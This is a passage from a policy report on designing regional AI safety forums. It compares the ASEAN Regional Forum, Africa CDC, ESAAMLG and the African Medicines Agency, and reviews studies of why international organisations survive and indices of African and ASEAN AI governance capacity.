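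Emmers and Tan accept that a large membership, weak institutions and concern for sovereignty held the forum back, but they don't think these factors fully explain its failure. The European Union practised preventive diplomacy with just as many members. The six-government talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and ASEAN's talks with China on the South China Sea also made some progress. Emmers and Tan therefore blame the way the forum turned ASEAN's informal habits into fixed rules, which left governments few options when a dispute touched on sovereignty.

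Their comparison is limited because the other Asian talks involved fewer governments and dealt with one dispute at a time, while the European Union has common institutions that the forum lacks. But informality seems to have helped the forum. In 1996 China held military exercises to intimidate Taiwan, and the United States sent two groups of warships to the area. The forum's meeting that year gave China and the United States an occasion to talk without the forum having to formally decide to mediate.

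The forum's activity is hard to assess. ASEAN (2026) lists 18 meetings and other activities in the year to July 2026, including training on ferry safety and a workshop on digital failures in critical infrastructure. Many co-chairs of such meetings had not finished their reports, and ministers gave them until 1 December. *The ASEAN Regional Forum* (Abad, 2017) records that an earlier plan promised work towards a centre for sharing information on cross-border threats. The 2026 plan's section on terrorism and crime does not mention the centre.

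The forum could not manage the conflict between Thailand and Cambodia in 2025. The Jakarta Post's *Why the ARF cannot intervene in the Thai-Cambodian dispute* (2025), an opinion article from early July, describes the forum as a platform for dialogue rather than a judge or crisis manager. When fighting broke out later that month, Malaysia hosted the ceasefire talks as ASEAN's chair.

Governments still find the forum worth attending. In July 2026 ministers made an exception to their freeze on new participants and admitted the United Kingdom as the 28th. Abad cites the scholar Michael Leifer, who saw the forum as a useful addition to the balance of power and thought it a mistake to expect more. The forum has done reasonably well by that standard, since the United States and China still meet there, and has failed mainly by the standard of its own three-stage plan.

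The plan had no dates and no test for moving from one stage to the next, so a government that preferred the first stage could prevent the move to the second by continuing to object. A mandate for an AI forum could require incident reporting to begin in the third year unless members agree to postpone it. A reluctant government would then need everyone else's consent to delay it.

The forum also has a smaller practice worth copying, which is to keep a directory of national contacts for digital security. The Manila plan calls for updating the directory every year and testing whether the contacts can be reached. An AI forum could use the same test to find out which focal points have changed jobs.

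### Coordination in emergencies: Africa CDC

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) grew out of a summit on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in Abuja in July 2013. Leaders there saw a need for a centre that would do research, share knowledge and help countries respond to emergencies, according to the African Union's *Statute of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention*. The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa the following year made that need more urgent. The statute took effect on 31 January 2016, and the centre opened in Addis Ababa a year later to serve all 55 member states.

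Africa CDC began as a specialised technical institution of the African Union. Its experts could advise governments and train laboratory staff, but the centre relied on the Union for much of its administration. COVID-19 made that arrangement seem too slow. In February 2022 the heads of state decided that Africa CDC should become autonomous and asked the Executive Council to consider the necessary changes to the statute. The Council approved the changes in July.

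The biggest change was that Africa CDC gained the power to declare health emergencies and coordinate the response. According to Jerving (2022), in *African Union passed statute giving Africa CDC more independence*, a report for the development news site Devex, the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa had objected that this would duplicate its own work and had lobbied governments across the continent.

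Africa CDC first used the power on 13 August 2024, when it declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease spreading from the Democratic Republic of Congo. The World Health Organization declared a global emergency the next day. The two organisations then published a joint response plan, so the overlap did not prevent them from working together. Africa CDC's declaration drew attention to the outbreak, but it still depended on others for vaccines. The first doses reached Congo about three weeks after the declaration, donated by the European Union.

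Africa CDC's finances changed less than its authority. The African Union's *Decision on the Operationalization of Africa CDC* turned the Union's COVID-19 fund into the Africa Epidemics Fund and made Africa CDC its secretariat. This gave the agency a way to raise money for outbreaks but did not guarantee contributions. Outside donors have been very important. In 2021, the Mastercard Foundation promised $1.3 billion over three years for a vaccination programme with Africa CDC.

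The decision also put a Director General in charge of the staff and gave heads of state, or their nominees, a direct part in governing the agency, so an expert's warning can reach a president in fewer steps. Moving the staff out of the Commission's administration took longer than changing the statute. Some key steps remained in January 2023, according to *Africa CDC's final steps to operational autonomy* (Jerving, 2023). That July, *Africa CDC takes another step toward greater autonomy* (Jerving, 2023) still described the change as a work in progress. An agency that leaves its parent's administration needs its own rules for hiring, buying and accounting, and an outbreak may come before those rules are ready.

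Africa CDC's main weakness is its dependence on outside money. In February 2026 the Assembly asked governments and partners to ensure that global partnerships strengthen member states' own commitments rather than replace them, according to Africa CDC's statement on the summit. The request suggests that those commitments were not yet secure.

An AI forum could also start inside the Commission and gain independence later. But Africa CDC's promotion followed a pandemic that had affected every member, and an AI forum may never get such an obvious reason to expand. Its founders could write a mandate that requires heads of state to review the forum's powers after five years, even if nothing has gone badly wrong.

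### Reporting: the Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group

The Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group (ESAAMLG) persuades governments to let their neighbours inspect them. Its members founded it in Arusha, Tanzania, in 1999 with a memorandum of understanding. It has about 20 member states and a secretariat in Dar es Salaam. It relies on member contributions and donor support. Ministers form its council, and senior officials do the detailed work.

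ESAAMLG checks its members against rules written by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris that the G7 countries set up in 1989. Among other things, the FATF's 40 recommendations call for banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Regional groups around the world apply the recommendations to their own members through mutual evaluation, in which officials from some countries assess another country.

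Each evaluation takes about 14 months and needs five or six experts from different fields, according to the training guide *Mutual Evaluation Report Process*. After its officials receive training, the country's government answers a detailed questionnaire about its laws and institutions. The experts compare the answers with the recommendations and write a scoping note identifying the risks they want to examine closely.

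They then visit the country, usually for about two weeks. They question ministries, police, prosecutors and banks, and ask for evidence such as convictions and seized assets. A government that did well on the questionnaire by pointing to a good law will struggle during the visit if nobody has used that law.

The draft report rates how far the country's laws and institutions meet each of the 40 recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant. It also rates results in 11 areas, from high to low effectiveness. The country can challenge the draft at a face-to-face meeting with the experts. Delegates from the other members then discuss and approve the report in plenary, and the group publishes it.

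The process continues after publication. Under FATF procedures, the plenary also adopts a roadmap of the most important actions the country should take. The country must then report on its progress, and serious cases can go to an FATF group that reviews high-risk countries. GIABA, ESAAMLG's West African counterpart, follows the same model. It has separate procedures for forming the assessment team, choosing reviewers and selecting the experts for follow-up, so the people who judge a country's progress need not be the ones who first assessed it (GIABA, 2026).

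Governments cooperate partly because they take turns inspecting each other. An official who inspects a neighbour this year may have to answer that neighbour's questions later, which is a reason to be fair. Inspectors also learn how other countries solve problems that their own countries share.

The FATF adds much stronger pressure by publishing a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to fix them. The list carries no fine, but foreign banks may respond with extra checks, slower payments or closed accounts. These cost local companies and banks money, which gives them a reason to press their government to act.

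South Africa belongs to both ESAAMLG and the FATF. An October 2021 evaluation of the country found serious weaknesses, and its parliament amended five laws in December 2022. The FATF still put South Africa on the grey list in February 2023 because it also wanted evidence that investigators and regulators were using their powers. The country left the list in October 2025 after completing an agreed action plan.

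Its parliament acted after the report but before the listing, so the threat of being listed may have been enough to change the law. The evaluation must also have helped, since parliament learned from it which laws to change. The two effects are hard to measure separately because countries that receive a bad report also face the threat of being listed.

The system has drawbacks. Full evaluations are years apart, and preparing for one takes up much of the time of many officials in a small country. Banks trying to satisfy inspectors may turn away poor customers who lack identity papers. Most ESAAMLG members also had little say in the rules, because for many years South Africa was the only African country in the FATF itself. An AI forum that borrowed its standard from abroad would face the same complaint, which Orembo has already made about AI testing.

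### Harmonisation: from shared medicine reviews to an agency

A company that wants to sell a malaria drug in six African countries may have to apply to six regulators, each with its own forms and questions. The African Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation programme began in 2009 to reduce this repetition. It works through the Regional Economic Communities, and the East African Community was among the first to show that regulators could review applications together.

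In a joint review, assessors from several countries study one dossier of evidence on a medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness. They make a single recommendation, and each national regulator then decides whether to license the medicine. Small regulators get access to expertise they lack without giving up their legal powers. The programme also encourages reliance, where one regulator uses another's assessment instead of repeating the work.

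According to the programme's own accounts, approval times in East Africa fell from as much as two years to around one. Such figures depend on which step is counted as the end of the process. If assessors finish a joint review in eight months but a national regulator takes ten more to issue the licence, patients in that country have waited a year and a half. A fair measure of harmonisation would count the time until each country reaches its decision.

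National laws also have to allow this kind of cooperation. In January 2016 the African Union's heads of state adopted a model law on medical products, which gave parliaments a common starting point.

The African Medicines Agency came next. Heads of state adopted its treaty in February 2019, and it came into force on 5 November 2021, a month after Cameroon became the 15th country to deposit its ratification. Pink Sheet's *African Medicines Agency To Be Established In 2022* reported that the agency was meant to be running in 2022. It started at least two years late. The Pharma Letter's *Africa's drug regulator* (2026) says the agency's headquarters in Kigali became operational in late 2024, while Health Policy Watch's *Thirty-nine of the AU's 55 Member States Are Now Aligned* says the agency began operating in October 2025.

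Ratification was slow even among countries that supported the treaty. The African Union's *List of Countries Which Have Signed, Ratified/Acceded to the Treaty* (2023) shows that Algeria signed in July 2019 but did not ratify until June 2021. Burundi signed that month and still had not ratified by February 2023. According to Health Policy Watch, South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia had not signed the treaty when it was about to come into force. The agency therefore started without several of the continent's largest countries.

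Membership has grown since then. Early in 2026, Health Policy Watch's *Call for 24 Countries to Ratify African Medicines Agency Treaty 'Without Delay'* reported 31 ratifications. A later count reached 33, with Kenya among the newest members, while 16 states had not signed the treaty. In August 2026, AMATA (2026), an alliance that promotes the agency, was still urging all 55 states to ratify.

The African Medicines Agency also needs its own money. The European Medicines Agency provided funding and technical advice, and the World Health Organization helped design the pilot procedures. The African agency's Director General, Delese Mimi Darko, wants it to be financially self-reliant by 2030. It opened too recently for a useful comparison of approval times before and after.

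The agency's incomplete membership is a serious weakness, but regulators did not have to wait for the treaty and had been reviewing medicines jointly for years before the agency opened. AI regulators could also start early by jointly evaluating one widely used product, such as a chatbot that gives health advice in Swahili. If the work proved useful, governments would have a practical reason to support a model law or a permanent agency later.

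### What made meetings produce action

The four bodies differ in almost every respect, including how governments founded them.

| | ASEAN Regional Forum | Africa CDC | ESAAMLG | Medicines programme and agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Concept paper, 1995 | Statute, in force 2016 | Memorandum, 1999 | Programme, 2009; treaty, in force 2021 |
| Members | 28 participants | All 55 African Union states | About 20 states | 33 states had ratified the treaty in 2026 |
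| Secretariat | Unit in the ASEAN Secretariat since 2004 | Own staff under a Director General | Dar es Salaam | Kigali |
| Funding | Participants and voluntary contributions | African Union, epidemics fund and donors | Members and donors | Members and outside partners |
| Main product | Talks, workshops and a yearly security publication | Emergency declarations and help for countries | Published ratings and follow-up | Joint reviews of medicines |
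| Main failure | Preventive diplomacy stalled | Dependence on outside money | Burden on small states and little say over the rules | Slow and incomplete ratification |

Three of the four bodies produce something that outsiders can use. A foreign bank can use an ESAAMLG report to decide how closely to check payments, a company can use a joint medicine review to get its product on sale, and donors can respond to an emergency declaration from Africa CDC. The ASEAN Regional Forum mostly produces statements and training, and few outsiders have to change their plans if a statement is late.

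The more active bodies also break their work into specific cases. An official can finish reviewing one medicine or one country's laws, and colleagues can see whether the work is done, but "strengthening cooperation" has no obvious end. In the Manila plan, ministers promised "specific, actionable and measurable" action lines, but many begin with verbs such as "promote" or "encourage".

Staff also matter, especially in an emergency. Africa CDC's staff, for example, can begin work before ministers meet. But more staff would not have given the ASEAN Regional Forum a role in a dispute whose parties wanted it to stay out.

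The subject each body deals with may explain much of the difference. Health ministers generally want an outbreak to end, and regulators want to keep fake medicines off the market. Governments in the ASEAN Regional Forum claim the same islands and arm themselves against each other, so a better mandate might not have helped much.

Four cases are too few to settle this, particularly because each was chosen to illustrate a different function. All four bodies also survived, so they cannot show whether failed organisations had the same features. Statistical studies of many organisations are better suited to that question.

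### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Few developers of advanced AI are based in Africa or Southeast Asia. ESAAMLG's members can inspect banks in their own countries and order them to change their procedures. They would have much less power over a company in California or Hangzhou that had no local office, and a government that blocked the company's product might also cut off local users. A regional forum would have more influence over the hospitals, banks and ministries that use AI, because national law already applies to them.

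AI also changes too quickly for a 14-month evaluation. A company could replace its model several times before delegates discussed the report. Countries' safety arrangements change more slowly, so a forum could evaluate those instead, and its findings would still be useful a year later. Inspectors could check whether a government has a working focal point, whether hospitals know where to report a failure, and whether any regulator can suspend a dangerous system.

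There is no agreed AI test comparable to the FATF's 40 recommendations or the evidence a company submits with a new medicine. Two laboratories can give the same model different scores because they used different questions, languages or settings. National ratings based on such scores would start arguments about the test and give governments an easy excuse to ignore the results. A forum could still check compliance with simple duties, such as reporting a serious incident within ten days, while its technical experts worked on common tests.

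The outside pressure that supports ESAAMLG would be the hardest thing for an AI forum to reproduce, because no network of banks reacts when a country has weak AI safeguards. But governments buy AI systems for their own schools, hospitals and tax offices. If forum members agreed to buy only from companies that report serious failures to the regulators in every member state, companies would have a commercial reason to cooperate. Even a small country would then have some of the bargaining power of the whole regional market.

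## Statistical studies of which international organisations last and act

Of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815, 39% no longer exist, and many of the others achieve little. Three statistical studies look for what the survivors have in common. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) tracks almost every such organisation over two centuries. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examines which economic organisations make progress as well as hold meetings. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) tests whether an organisation's staff and rules affect its chances of survival.

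All three studies started from the same database, which leaves out bodies that existing organisations create. An AI forum inside the African Union or ASEAN would not appear in it, so the findings apply to such a forum only by analogy.

| | Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Gray | Debre and Dijkstra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, followed to 2015 | 70 economic organisations, 1948 to 2013 | 150 of the 534 organisations in the database, 1815 to 2014 |
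| What counts as dead | Dissolution, expiry, merger, replacement or ten years without activity | No activity in a given year | Dissolution, fewer than three members, no secretariat or ten years without a full meeting; mergers and replacements counted separately |
| Measure of activity | None beyond alive or dead | Yearly meetings and trade between members | None beyond alive or dead |
| Main result | 39% had died | 52% alive, 38% "zombies", 10% dead | Organisations with more than 50 staff died much less often |

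The definitions affect the results. If an organisation met for two years and then did nothing for eight, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni would still count it as alive, while Gray would count it as dead for those eight years.

### How organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that the organisations that died had lasted 23 years on average. Of the 218 deaths, 22% came within ten years of founding and 51% within twenty, so about a fifth of all the organisations in her data died within two decades. A first mandate of ten years, the minimum that Segun and colleagues want for an African forum, would cover only half of this high-risk period.

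Of the organisations that ended, 61 were replaced by a successor and 40 merged with another or became part of it. Members formally dissolved 58, and another 48 lapsed when governments stopped sending money or people without ever deciding to close them. An AI forum could easily end in this last way, since a ministry can stop responding without having to explain why.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used survival analysis, which compares organisations of the same age, to estimate how much different features raise or lower the risk of death. In her model, the risk for African organisations was about six times that for global ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when she left out mergers and replacements. The raw figures are also closer than the model suggests, with 41% of regional organisations dead against 28% of global ones. African organisations seem to have reorganised often,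 which is less worrying than if cooperation had stopped.

Survival also varied by field. Technical and scientific organisations had a lower risk of death than economic ones, while security organisations had a higher risk when mergers and replacements were left out. The First World War shows the contrast, although the numbers are small. Of the 19 technical organisations that existed when it began, 17 survived, including the International Telecommunication Union, while both security organisations died.

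An AI forum would do both technical and security work. Common testing methods resemble the technical standards that governments kept using through the war, but hostile uses of AI could divide members as military questions do. The forum could protect its technical work by giving it a separate sub-group and budget, so that a dispute over a cyberattack would not stop officials from comparing test results.

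Organisations with more members also lasted longer. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that they have more resources and can stay useful to some members when others lose interest. She warns that successful organisations attract members, so size may be partly a result of success. A forum that automatically includes all 55 African Union states has not had to attract any of them, so it may not get the same benefit.

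### Organisations that meet but make no progress

Gray calls an organisation a zombie if it still operates but makes little progress towards its goals. The economic organisations she studied all aimed to liberalise trade between their members, so she used that trade as a common measure of output. She compared it with the predictions of a standard model based on factors such as the size of two countries' economies, the distance between them and whether they share a language. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once in a year and its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a zombie if it met but they traded less.

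One objection to this measure is that trade depends on much besides a secretariat. The measure can also miss success in other fields. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, achieved little on trade but became an important peacekeeping organisation. Gray's results agree well with other researchers' ratings of regional economic organisations. A similar test for an AI forum, however, should use a measure closer to the forum's own work, such as the number of incident warnings that led a government to act.

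Gray expected organisations to do better if they could attract good staff and let them work independently. She measured independence on a scale from 0, for no institutions above the member states, to 5, for institutions that make the main decisions. An organisation scored 2 if its institutions gathered information and gave advice, and 4 if they could veto proposals, as in the European Union. She scored what institutions did in practice, since many treaties grant powers that governments never let institutions use.

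She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the extra pay that the US State Department gives employees for working in difficult cities. This extra pay was zero in Brussels, 25% in Jakarta and 50% in Freetown, Sierra Leone. She then compared each secretariat's city with others in its region.

As expected, organisations with more independent institutions were more likely to be alive, and those in less attractive cities were more likely to be zombies. ASEAN is an exception, because Gray counts it as alive although it scored only 1 for independence and has its secretariat in Jakarta. An organisation with a weak secretariat can evidently remain alive if its members want it to work.

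The Caribbean Community, a trade organisation, is an example of how staffing can decline. A review that Gray quotes found that its committed senior staff were near or past retirement and that there were too few people to replace them. Young recruits tended to leave once they had an impressive entry on their CVs. An AI forum could lose people even faster, because specialists who can test models can find well-paid jobs in industry.

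In a later policy brief for the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research, Gray compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. She distinguishes life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. This approach would suit a new AI forum because it has no obvious equivalent of trade figures. If a forum handled 40 incident reports in its second year and five in its fourth, members would have reason to ask what had gone wrong, even if it had held every scheduled meeting.

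### Secretariats, rules and outside shocks

Debre and Dijkstra found the strongest link between staff and survival. They divided organisations into those with more than 50 permanent staff and those with fewer, reasoning that small secretariats mainly organise meetings, while larger ones also help make policy. By 2014, 36 of their 150 organisations had died, 16 had given way to a successor and nine had become part of another organisation.

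Their estimates imply that a large secretariat was associated with a 77% to 90% lower risk of death, depending on the model. Only four organisations with large secretariats died. Three of them, including the League of Nations, ended after German rearmament, the Second World War or the collapse of the Soviet bloc.

The fourth was the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, an early organisation for cooperation on computing. Despite its large staff, its members dissolved it after the field changed quickly and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, began to compete with it. This is only one case, but it is the closest in the study to an AI forum.

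The way staff was measured could exaggerate the result. Exact numbers were available for only 100 organisations, and most of those without them had died, merged or been replaced. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if descriptions of it gave no sign of a sizeable staff. Some organisations may therefore count as small partly because they died and left few records. Debre and Dijkstra also checked older yearbooks and found that organisations rarely moved between the two groups, which makes it less likely that many large ones had shrunk before they died.

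The rules in founding treaties mattered less than Debre and Dijkstra expected. Clauses that let governments amend a treaty or withdraw from it had no clear link with survival. This is only weak evidence against putting a review date in an AI forum's mandate, because most treaties contain such clauses, which leaves few organisations without them for comparison. Majority voting was associated with a higher risk of an organisation's death in roughly its first ten years and a lower risk later. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions may take time to settle.

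They also found some evidence that organisations with a single task became more vulnerable as they aged. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni likewise found a lower risk among general-purpose organisations, although the result was statistically weak. A broad mandate may help a forum find new work when an old problem disappears, but a small staff with many tasks may finish none of them.

The researchers disagree about outside shocks. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant link between an organisation's death and wars among its members or falls in their national income. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up covering 1815 to 2016, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. Debre and Dijkstra's explanation is that such shocks mainly kill organisations without large secretariats. If they are right, an AI forum with a small secretariat would be vulnerable.

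Later research adds exceptions to both views. In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre confirm that major organisations die less often than minor ones but identify 21 major organisations that have died since 1815. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that some withdrawals speed an organisation's death, whereas the departure of a region's dominant power can lead to reform.

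### Informal and overlapping bodies

Governments can also cooperate without a founding treaty or a permanent secretariat, as they do in the G20. Such informal bodies can start quickly and change their agenda easily because no parliament has to ratify anything. But they have less authority over their members and usually have no independent staff to check whether governments keep their promises.

Debre and Dijkstra cite research in which Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal found informal bodies to be "remarkably durable". A yearly meeting may survive because it costs little and no government gains much by ending it, so its survival is weak evidence that it is useful. For an AI forum that starts informally, better evidence would be that governments answer each other's questions between meetings.

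The effect of overlap between organisations is harder to assess. Debre and Dijkstra counted the organisations working in the same field and region, and found no significant link between that count and whether an organisation died. Gray found no clear effect on vitality either. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni still suspects that competition for money and expertise caused some of the deaths after the Cold War, and suggests that future research examine this.

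A simple count may miss harmful overlap. Two organisations with the same members can divide the work sensibly or compete for the same few experts. Gray describes two African trade organisations with largely the same members, one based in Gaborone, Botswana, and the other in Lusaka, Zambia. An official from a country that belongs to both would probably prefer Gaborone, where the US State Department paid its staff no hardship supplement. African AI bodies could compete for specialists in the same way, even if their mandates did not conflict.

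### How many African Union decisions governments carry out

A forum with a good secretariat can still achieve little if governments ignore its decisions. In September 2017 Alpha Condé, Guinea's president and the African Union's chair that year, told Cameroon Tribune that the Union had taken 1,500 decisions over the years with nothing concrete to show for them. He was citing Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, who had led the Union's reform since 2016.

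The figure counts decisions and does not show what share of them were carried out. "Nothing concrete" is also plainly too strong, since the Union had opened Africa CDC by then. But two decisions from the reform itself support the complaint.

- Leaders decided in July 2016 to pay for the Union's budget with a levy on imports, as Kagame (2017), in *Address by the RPF Chairman, President Kagame at the retreat*, reminded them six months later. In February 2026 member states' contributions were still far below the Union's target.
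- In January 2017 leaders agreed to clarify the division of labour between the Union, the Regional Economic Communities and other institutions, according to Kagame (2017), in *Report on the Implementation of the Decision on the Institutional Reform*. The Assembly now expects to adopt an agreement on this in January 2027, ten years later.

Other parts of the reform went better. When Kagame handed the work over to Kenya's president in February 2024, he reported that the Union had raised almost $400 million for its Peace Fund, according to allAfrica. Results like this show that the Union can carry out difficult decisions, but not how often it does.

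An implementation rate depends on what counts as implementation. In June 2024, the Peace and Security Council requested an advisory group, a study and a common position on AI. By April 2026, only the advisory group existed. The rate is one in three if only finished work counts, but an official who also counted unfinished work could claim all three.

An AI forum could avoid this confusion by recording with each decision the task, the office responsible, the deadline and the evidence that would show completion. A decision such as "Each member will name a focal point by 1 March" is easy to check, and the secretariat could publish the share of members that had done so.

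### A small secretariat and a part-time host

Suppose two regions each set up an AI forum with 20 member states. In one, six permanent staff work for the forum in the parent body's secretariat. In the other, three officials in the host country's digital ministry spend a day a week on it. Based on the studies, how differently would we expect the two forums to develop?

Debre and Dijkstra's result does not show whether a forum with a staff of six would outlast a part-time forum with no permanent secretariat, because both have far fewer than 50 staff. The lower risk of death among large organisations cannot be assumed to apply to a team of six. The part-time forum would resemble the informal bodies that often last a long time. Both forums might well still exist after ten years.

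Gray's findings suggest that the two forums would differ more in what they do. If the six staff can collect incident reports and advise ministers, their forum would score about 2 on her scale of independence, compared with 0 or 1 for the part-time one. The forum with its own staff would probably publish its yearly report more regularly and follow up more warnings. The part-time forum would be more likely to become a zombie, particularly if an election or a budget crisis kept the host's officials busy. But a committed host with three good officials could easily do better than six poorly chosen staff.

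These expectations rest on associations and are not forecasts. Governments that badly want to cooperate on AI may both pay for a large staff and renew the forum's mandate, while those that care little may do neither. Organisations with large staffs would then tend to last longer even if the staff contributed nothing to their survival. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem and leave causation to further research.

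There is some evidence that staff have an independent effect. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency lobbied other governments to give more and kept working. Gray also argues that governments rarely found an organisation they expect to fail, and that they cannot foresee how a headquarters city will change. Guyana, for example, was relatively prosperous when the Caribbean Community placed its secretariat there. These examples make it plausible that good staff help, but they do not show how much six people would add to an AI forum.

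Forums inside larger organisations may also differ from independent organisations in how long they last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left such forums out partly because states usually join them automatically, and she cites earlier research showing that they ceased to exist at a significantly higher rate than independent organisations between 1981 and 1992. A parent body can often close a forum, or move its staff to other work, without any parliament's approval. The six staff would therefore be more secure if only ministers could abolish their posts than if a single head of department could reassign them.

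## Surveys of national capacity and the choice of members

A forum's staff depend on what member governments can send them, and many African governments would have little to send. Segun and colleagues used the Global Index on Responsible AI, an international survey, to look for work on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. Of the 41 African countries in the survey, 11 (26.8%) showed some activity, and only Kenya showed it in all three of the index's categories of evidence.

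### How the Global Index gathers evidence

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) assesses countries in three categories: government frameworks, such as laws and strategies; government actions, such as programmes that put them into practice; and initiatives by universities, companies and civil society groups. Researchers in 138 countries each completed a survey of 1,862 questions, with 98 on each of 19 subjects, and a separate team reviewed the answers. The index gives scores from 0 to 100, adjusted using outside data on how effective each country's frameworks and actions were likely to be.

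A country needed evidence in only one category to count among the 11, so a university project could be enough even if the government had done nothing. The figure may therefore overstate how many governments were working on AI safety. It could also leave out governments whose cyber agencies test AI in secret, because that work leaves no public evidence.

The data run from November 2021 to November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. South Africa's draft AI policy framework has a section on safety, but it was published in 2024, too late to be included. Kenya's evidence included a government plan that only called for a future AI strategy to ensure safety.

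The index also isn't independent of the proposal it supports. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the index and led the paper calling for an African Union forum, and five people co-wrote both. The overlap does not make the figures wrong, but founders should not treat the two as separate evidence that Africa needs a forum.

### What the newer edition adds

The second edition, published in July 2026, covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, from November 2023 to September 2025. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the African average was 22 out of 100, compared with about 35 worldwide. Only Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco scored above the world average.

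This edition distinguishes between adopting a policy and implementing it. Researchers found 170 cases in which an African country's framework covered one of the index's topics, but the framework was legally binding in only 21% of them. They found evidence of implementation for about two-thirds of African frameworks on labour and skills, but only a fifth of those on ethics and sustainability. The new edition groups its subjects differently, so its scores do not show whether the 26.8% figure for safety has risen.

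Nigeria climbed 42 places to 38th in the Global Responsible AI Index, according to 360 Mozambique's *Nigeria Tops Africa in 2026 Global Responsible AI Index* (2026). Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) attributes the country's recognition to its work on AI literacy and children's rights. Nigeria's score of 45.93 put it just ahead of Singapore and China. Singapore has an AI safety institute and Chinese companies build some of the world's most advanced models, so a high score does not show that a country can test such models.

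Rankings also depend on who makes them and what they count. A Chinese index published the same month put China second in the world for AI governance, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). South Africa is missing from the Global Index's African top six but is the only African country in a Stanford University ranking of 36 countries, as Bizcommunity's *How African countries rank on AI competitiveness in 2026* reports. The IMF presentation *Responsible AI Readiness Index* criticises another well-known index for assessing responsible AI partly by the number of strategy papers published each year.

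The second edition of the Global Index omits at least 16 African Union members. A newer African AI Policy Tracker follows strategies and regulations in every member state, according to Graphic Online's *New AI governance platform seeks to map Africa’s digital future*. The tracker could help a secretariat find the right ministry in the omitted countries.

### Readiness in Southeast Asia

ASEAN's members also differ widely in capacity. The *ASEAN Digital Outlook*, launched in Manila on 10 February 2026, reports that digital maturity and institutional capacity are uneven and that gaps persist in skills and preparation for cyberattacks. The ASEAN Foundation developed the study with the digital senior officials, who would receive the AI safety network's work and could act on the study's findings.

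The foundation presented a second study at the same event, on AI in education in ten ASEAN countries. In Vietnam, almost 90% of students reported using generative AI, but only about a quarter had received formal training, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). These figures suggest a need for public education. The study covered students, teachers and parents, so it provides little evidence about whether Vietnam's government could investigate a faulty AI system.

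Google's charitable arm supported both studies. Google sells AI tools to schools and governments, so it has an interest in how the region defines readiness. Training people to use AI well is useful, but a company has less reason to pay for a study of whether regulators can take its products off the market.

### Published policy and working capacity

Kenya's AI policies are far more developed than its ability to apply them. It leads Africa on the first edition's safety measure, and its communications regulator has set up a supervised scheme for testing new AI applications. But Orembo notes that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported advanced systems. Most of its AI research money comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026), and it has no dedicated AI law.

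CIPESA's *Kenya Doesn’t Have an AI Regulation Gap, It Has an Accountability Gap* argues that new AI laws will not protect citizens if the state lacks checks on its power. The Global Index's second edition documents unacceptably risky uses of AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, two of which are among Africa's six highest scorers.

According to Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026), the methods for checking whether an AI system deserves trust have developed mainly in rich countries and leave many risks in developing countries unaddressed. This is one reason technical skills are scarce.

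A forum could measure working capacity more directly than an index can. Its secretariat could send every focal point a practice warning about a faulty medical chatbot and record how long each country took to alert its hospitals. The results might show that some countries with no AI strategy can do this within a day and that some with impressive strategies never reply.

### Four ways to choose members

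The surveys make it difficult to design a forum that is both representative and expert.

| Design | Legitimacy | Speed | Cost | Expertise | Who could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal seat for every state | High | Slow | Many delegates | Very uneven | Delegations with enough staff to write the drafts |
| Small expert group chosen by region | Weak with governments | Fast | Low | High | Whoever appoints the experts, and a few universities |
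| Core of willing states, open to others | Limited at first | Fast | Shared by a few | Fairly high | Founding members |
| Full membership, with able states doing technical work | High | Moderate | Higher, because of testing | High where needed | States that run the tests |

**An equal seat for every state** gives each government the same information and the same vote. If the pattern from 2021 to 2023 held across the African Union, about 40 of the 55 delegates would come from countries with no recorded work on AI safety. They could still contribute, because a health ministry can report a failure it cannot explain. But most would be reacting to texts written by a few better-staffed delegations.

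A small ministry may have only one official who understands AI, and losing that person to a meeting for a week would be a more serious problem than the expense of travel. If each trip to Addis Ababa cost $3,000, a meeting of 55 delegates would cost $165,000 and a meeting of ten experts $30,000, which is a modest difference for an intergovernmental body.

A small expert group avoids much of this burden. Drawing members from each region, as the African Union's Advisory Group does, prevents one part of Africa from holding every seat. But a minister whose country has nobody in the group could easily ignore its advice.

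A core of willing states could start sooner, but it would need a fair way to choose its members. Picking the six African countries above the world average would leave out central and southern Africa, while using Stanford's ranking would leave only South Africa. It would be better to admit any state that accepts a few duties, such as naming a focal point, sharing incident reports and lending a staff member.

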